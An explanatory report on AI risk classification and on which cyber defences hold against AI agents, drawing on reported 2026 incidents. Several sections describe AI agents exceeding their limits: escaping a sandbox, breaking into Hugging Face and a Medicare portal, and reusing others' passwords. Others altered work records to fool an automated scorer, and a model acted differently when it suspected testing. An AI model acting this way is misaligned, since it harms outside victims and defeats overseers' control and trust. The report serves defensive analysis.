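Some assessments exaggerate what AI does by itself. In early 2024 fraudsters persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. They used AI to fake his colleagues, including the chief financial officer, on a video call. The fraudsters chose the victim and the story, and they kept the money. The case may appear in a list of AI incidents, but it is not evidence that AI systems commit fraud on their own.

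Counting it that way leads to the wrong defence. Monitoring the company's own agents for strange behaviour would have found nothing, but requiring staff to call back on a known number before making a large transfer would probably have stopped the payment. The error could also be large. AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases in Miessler's count, so treating all 289 as evidence of AI acting alone would exaggerate that evidence more than elevenfold.

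An organisation can also neglect basic security because it is focused on a more dramatic danger. Suppose the company in the worked example could spend $50,000 a year on better logins and cut the attackers' chance of success from 5 percent to 1 percent, which would reduce its expected losses by $320,000 a year. Someone proposes spending the $50,000 instead on preparations for an AI disaster that would cost $10 billion. The expected yearly loss from that disaster is $10,000 if its yearly chance is one in a million, and $1 million if the chance is one in 10,000. Nobody has the evidence to choose between those figures, so people can use this calculation to justify almost any budget.

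This is a reason to keep such estimates separate from better-supported ones, and to fund login security whatever anyone believes about the disaster, but not to ignore the disaster. A furniture shop can do little about it, but a government or a company that trains large models can, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

Qi and colleagues describe two opposite errors among AI developers. A developer concerned mainly with attackers may reject a cheap measure because a determined person could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. One concerned mainly with accidents may overlook what an attacker could do. The researchers see a sign of the second error in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. A word count is crude evidence, but they add that none of the five mentions dealt with the security of the AI itself.

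### How official lists sort the risks

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, cite a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risks and add one from their own auditing firm. They also point out that the major regulations predate the use of AI agents. Three of the most influential classifications separate hacking from uncontrolled AI in different ways.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by cause. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises its three categories as malicious use, in which someone intentionally does harm with AI; malfunctions, in which a system fails or goes outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, cyberattacks come under malicious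 use and loss of control under malfunctions. These categories suit most cases, but an agent that hacks without orders fits two of them, because its cyberattack is also a malfunction.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. This is useful for assessing agents, because an agent that can break into a network may or may not tend to do so.

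OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts risks mainly by ability, tracking biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI considers harm from a malicious user and harm from a misaligned model acting by itself, and it plans separate safeguards for them. Refusing dangerous requests and checking who gets access are meant to stop the user, while restricting the model's permissions and monitoring what it does are meant to stop the model.

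| List | A person uses AI to hack | An AI agent hacks without orders |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunction, though the act is a cyberattack |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence | Loss of control, cyber offence or both |
| OpenAI's framework | Cybersecurity, with safeguards against malicious users | Cybersecurity, with safeguards against a misaligned model |

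For this purpose OpenAI's arrangement is the clearest of the three, because it separates the ability from whoever might misuse it. According to the 2025 text, a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. The Hugging Face incident still happened, during a test from which OpenAI had left out several safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs.

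OpenAI's two danger levels resemble the distinction between degree and kind. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level may create a new kind of threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases Astra's Critical rating on the model's ability, given the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Skilled teams of people can already do this, so the ability may not be new.

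The framework covers only extreme harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The CrowdStrike outage and NotPetya would both fall far short of that threshold on the usual estimates. An ordinary company that used the framework as a checklist would therefore leave out nearly all the harms it is likely to face.

The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not fit its criteria and needed solutions at the level of society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI still has to do its part even if wider solutions are needed. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulatory obligations, included harmful manipulation along with the other three risks in the EU code. A reader who consulted only one of the two OpenAI documents might therefore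 misunderstand how the company has treated persuasion.

### Should AI safety and AI security be separate?

Lin and colleagues want AI safety to cover harm that nobody meant to cause, and AI security to cover deliberate attacks. They illustrate the reason for this distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect accidental damage on the way, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If interference changes a letter, the checksum Bob calculates will not match hers. But a forger who changes the message can calculate a new checksum. To detect forgery, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

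The checksum defends well against noise but is useless against a forger. Similarly, a driverless car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical AI may be well protected against thieves but give worse advice to some patients. Lin and colleagues argue that keeping the terms apart helps funders, researchers and regulators choose the right methods. They criticise the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report for including malicious use under safety.

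The main argument for assessing them together is that one kind of failure often leads to the other. A hacker who takes control of a car can make it crash, and an AI assistant that trusts whatever it reads is easy to hijack. Separate teams may each assume the other is handling such cases. In the United States, makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered hackers. Congress passed a law on the same issue in 2022.

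Qi and colleagues use that example to argue that risk management must cover both explicitly. They agree with Lin and colleagues that the two fields need different methods, but they are more worried that people will use the same word for different things. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include protection from attackers, while officials write rules that leave it out. Translation adds to the problem, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas.

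The choice of word can also affect who is held liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that built no safeguards could be liable for harm its model does. If the company followed good practice and a user broke through its safeguards, a court might decide that the user rather than the company caused the harm. A company therefore has an interest in describing a failure as an attack, though it has no such user to blame when an agent acted without orders.

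Sorting threats by intent works less well for the victim. Hugging Face had to respond to a break-in before it knew that the intruders were AI agents, so it could not base its response on intent. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident was mainly a safety failure, because nobody there had meant it to happen, and the company could have considered both accidental and intended harm before it started the test.

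## Which defences against malware and hackers still work?

Most of the usual defences against malware and hackers still help somewhat against AI, because an AI system has to attack through the same computers and networks. But each defence assumes something about the attacker, and that assumption may hold when a person uses AI as a tool but fail when an AI agent takes harmful steps that nobody ordered.

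| Defence | What it assumes | AI as a tool | AI as an actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising known code | The attack reuses code that defenders have seen | Holds for old malware, not for newly written code | Mostly fails, because the agent is often the owner's own software |
| Patching | Defenders repair the flaw first | Holds, but they have less time | Holds for flaws they know about |
| Removing infected copies | Defenders can find every copy | Holds on their own machines, not on the attacker's | Holds while the developer controls the model |
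| Limiting access rights | An account can do only what its owner allows | Holds until the attacker gets a better account | Holds until the agent finds another password |
| Isolation | No path crosses the barrier | Holds if the barrier is complete | Holds if it also covers shared services |
| Monitoring behaviour | Harmful activity looks unusual, and somebody responds | Weaker if the attack resembles normal use | Stronger in one way, because the owner can read the agent's notes |
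| Punishment | The attacker fears it | Holds for people the police can reach | Fails for the agent, but may influence the company |

### Recognising known code

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that worms and botnets do the same thing on every machine they infect, so one shared signature can stop all the copies. They expect hacking agents to vary their methods and write new code as they go, so signatures would be harder to establish and soon out of date.

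This is a forecast, and criminals still reuse plenty of old malware that a scanner can easily block. A scanner is much less useful against an organisation's own agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI itself had trained and started, so a scanner at OpenAI would have had no foreign program to find.

### Why no program can detect every virus

A perfect detector would examine any program and always give the right answer about whether it was a virus. Cohen proved that nobody can write one:

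1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists.
2. Somebody writes a program, P, that runs D on P's own text.
3. If D's answer is "virus", P stops without infecting anything. If the answer is "not a virus", P copies itself into another program.
4. D is therefore wrong about P whichever answer it gives, so it isn't perfect.

Alan Turing had used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Adleman, whose class had given Cohen the idea of a virus, showed in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988) that identifying viruses, as he defined them, is harder than Turing's problem. Even a machine that could tell whether any program stops could not identify every virus.

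Antivirus software can be useful even if it misses some viruses, blocks a few harmless programs by mistake, or leaves a doubtful file for a person to examine. An administrator can also allow only programs on an approved list to run, which avoids having to judge whether an unknown program is a virus.

Detecting one known virus is also easier than detecting all possible ones. Adleman showed that a detector can always recognise files infected by a particular virus if that virus makes every program it infects longer. The detector could infect every possible shorter program with the virus and check whether any result matched the suspicious file. This would take too long to be practical, but a real scanner can look for the bytes the virus leaves behind.

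### What this means for testing AI models

In 1953, Henry Rice published a more general version of the proof that covers almost any question about what programs eventually do. So no method can determine, for every possible AI agent, whether it will ever do something harmful.

Testing AI may still be useful. The proof rules out any single method that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each word and always finishes, so in principle testers could check its response to every input of a given length.

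In practice, there are far too many inputs to test them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible inputs of just 20 fragments. Testers can check only a tiny sample. If they choose it well, they can learn a good deal about ordinary use, but less about unfamiliar situations or inputs that an attacker has chosen carefully.

Cohen's proof also illustrates a problem with tests that a program can recognise. In the proof, the program P defeats the detector by doing the opposite of what the detector predicts. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test would cause a milder form of this problem, and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than earlier models. Testers can respond by making their tests more like ordinary work, and developers can keep monitoring the model after release.

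### Patching within hours

Patching still works against both human attackers and AI agents, because a repaired flaw is closed to everyone, but it is difficult to do in time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the gap between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes a fall from days to hours, as Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports. The two statements probably measure different things, since their starting points are so far apart, but both put the present gap in hours.

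Suppose an organisation installs patches every 30 days, and a flaw that already has a patch becomes public at a random time between two patching days. If attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation always patches in time. If they need 10 hours, it patches in time only if the next patching day falls within those 10 hours, which has a probability of 10/720, or about 1.4 percent.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to tolerate more short outages of internet-facing services, and even the occasional bad patch, so that security flaws are fixed sooner. The CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage a bad update can do, so an organisation that patches faster also needs a quick way to undo a patch.

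Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos had found in a single release of its Firefox browser. Mozilla said the model had found far more flaws than usual, all of familiar types. However, defenders cannot patch a flaw until they find it, and OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

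### Why retraining is not like patching

The finger program that the Morris worm exploited didn't limit the length of a request. A programmer could find the instruction that read the request, add a limit, and check the new code by reading it. The rest of the program worked as before.

An AI model has no such instruction to correct. If a model tends to look for other people's passwords, its developers can add examples of better behaviour to the training data or reduce the reward when it misbehaves. But this changes weights that also produce the model's other behaviour, which may change too, so the developers have to test the model again.

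Retraining also tends to make unwanted behaviour rarer rather than impossible. Mythos 5.2, though much improved, still used passwords or files from outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. At that rate, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 independent runs is about 96 percent, though the behaviour should be much rarer in work that doesn't require an escape.

Retraining can address more than the single flaw a patch closes, because a model that has learned to respect other people's accounts may do so in situations its developers never thought of. A company can also replace a model on all its own servers at once, whereas a patch protects other people's machines only when their owners install it, as the Slammer worm showed. But a company can't retrain a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

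### Removing infected copies

Cleanup works only if defenders can find every copy of the malware. With AI agents, they also have to find what the agents leave behind. On 19 July, for example, a second OpenAI model regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left. The next day, according to OpenAI, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. They also began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch.

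Because OpenAI held the weights, it could also stop the model itself. It ended all training and use of the internal research model and moved the weights to restricted storage. An AI company can also close a criminal's account, but neither the company nor the victim can delete a model from the criminal's own computer.

### Limiting access rights

Access limits work even when nobody knows what the attacker wants. If the furniture shop's payment system rejects refunds above $200, the shop's agent can't refund $5,000, however persuasive an email is. The limit has to be in the payment system, because the agent may not follow a limit that is only in its instructions.

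Limiting access is the most useful conventional defence against an organisation's own AI agent, since the organisation decides what the agent can access. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain and allied countries issued joint guidance on AI agents that relies heavily on this defence. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and have a person approve actions with serious consequences.

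Access limits fail when an agent finds somebody else's password, as OpenAI's agents did. Shared passwords also make it hard for the owner to tell which agent did what. Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same login for the shared service until the company removed it from new work in early July. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that agents dealing with power companies and other critical services carry a digital identity that the operator can verify and record. This would help most with agents whose owners are willing to register them.

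The same group of countries, known as the Five Eyes, issued a second statement in June, this time about attackers who use AI. Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months rather than years. Cyber Daily lists the five things the agencies want organisations to do:

- remove unnecessary ways into their systems;
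- patch faster;
- deal with outdated technology;
- strengthen logins and review permissions;
- rehearse their response to a break-in.

A security manager could have written the June list ten years ago. Australia's Department of Home Affairs also told government bodies that they don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is sound advice for defending against people who use AI to exploit old weaknesses, but an organisation could do everything on the list and still give its own AI agent too much access.

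### Isolation

Cohen saw that a system could be completely safe from viruses only if its users severely restricted what they shared or what their programs could do. Most organisations can't work that way, so they isolate some machines and control the connections between the rest.

Isolation works only if no path crosses the barrier. OpenAI's test agents found one through the service that supplied their software, so a barrier has to cover every service the isolated machine can reach.

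Dividing a network into sections can still slow down an AI attacker. In April the Australian Cyber Security Centre reported that in tests a model often got stuck at these divisions, especially between office computers and industrial equipment, and needed a person's help to continue. That finding was out of date by May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's test network with industrial controls.

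OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that no single control is fully reliable and that organisations need several independent ones. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three independent controls. The chance of getting past all three is one in 1,000. But if 1,000 copies of an agent each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. The real figure may be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, but layers of defence still protect less well when an attacker can easily make many attempts. This makes it more important to limit the number of attempts or notice the early failures.

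### Monitoring behaviour

Monitoring depends on harmful activity looking different from normal activity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers' agents to be hard to tell apart from the legitimate agents that many companies now run. They note that attackers already divide their work among several models and services, so no single company sees all of it. Their suggested remedies include an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool their warnings, and decoy systems designed to attract hacking agents. Legitimate users have no reason to enter a decoy, so any activity there is suspicious.

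An organisation can watch its own agents more closely than any outsider, because it can record their actions and read the notes they write before acting. Some of the agents in the July incident tried to alter the records of their work to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that these agents described this very openly in their notes, and that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

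Rare events make monitoring difficult. In the earlier example, a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and overstep their instructions in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the oversteps and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary tasks would raise about 1,010 alarms a year, of which only nine or ten would be real. Staff who have checked 100 false alarms in a row may not look hard at the next one. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary tasks, roughly one alarm in twelve would be real.

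An alarm also has to lead to action, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the one on 27 June.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's report on the incident has a chapter of security lessons, about why the barriers failed, and a separate chapter of lessons for alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour match what its developers want. The alignment chapter is about why the agents tried to cross the barriers. It covers the cheating that training had rewarded, the agents' persistence with impossible tasks, and their habit of improvising ways to communicate.

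OpenAI restricted the outgoing connections of its research computers and barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. It now requires untrusted code from models to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in these systems. Most of these measures would also help against a human intruder.

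OpenAI's alignment measures apply only to the models it trains. It is adding material on unauthorised access and harm to outsiders early in training, and using other models later in training to score behaviour and discourage unsafe actions. It has also set thresholds for intervening in a training run, and now tests models meant only for internal use as well as those it plans to release.

OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' notes and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than a better alarm would.

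OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its methods after it knew what to look for. Several other measures were still under development when the report appeared in August. The report has no figure for how much retraining has reduced the behaviour. Its hundredfold reduction came from running a model with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products.

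### Computer misuse law

Criminal law can deter a person who hacks with AI about as well as one who hacks without it. The man who typed "recon this" intended to get into other people's computers, and using an agent is no defence. The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without being told to, because the main hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew.

In the United States, the broadest offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in this part of the law in 1986, partly to protect people who had got into a system by mistake. The Morris case established that prosecutors don't always have to show that the person also meant to do damage.

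Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar basic offence. A person must make a computer do something, intending to get access to a program or data, the access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The person need not have a particular computer in mind. For a separate offence of impairing a computer, recklessness about the damage can be enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

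If an employee asks an agent to fill in a spreadsheet and it breaks into another company's computers, the employee neither intended nor knew about the break-in. The agent can't be a defendant, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. A company can commit a crime, but for offences like these prosecutors normally have to show that someone acting for it had the guilty intention. Their case would be stronger if staff had learned that an agent was getting into other people's computers and let it carry on.

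A victim can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended a break-in. They could sue the developer that trained the AI agent or the business that used it without proper limits. The victim would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and they have not yet worked out how to divide responsibility between a developer and its customer.

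### The Medicare case

An OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal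 blocked its access to certain information, and the agent got round the block. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

The harm seems to have been small. Medicare handles data on more than 27 million people, as VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) notes, but researchers use this portal for aggregate statistics. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself and told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access. Australia began a forensic investigation.

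Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". The agent got only public information from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare's website, but documents released later show that it had tried to get more.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the break-in. News of it travelled slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
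|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
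| 24 September | Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, when it had known about the incident for at least 29 days. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. The government then took another two weeks, partly because OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, so the announcement came 97 days after the break-in.

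Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some specialists thought the company should be charged. The Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention and knowledge, much like the British one, so prosecutors would have faced the same difficulty. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

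In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to make such reports compulsory and to set up a regulator that can penalise AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the most advanced models will have to be independently evaluated.

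The government will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Prosecutors would then have to prove poor precautions instead of an intention to hack. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous. British law already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery.

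No prosecution followed. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027, and a new offence would not normally apply to events in June 2026.
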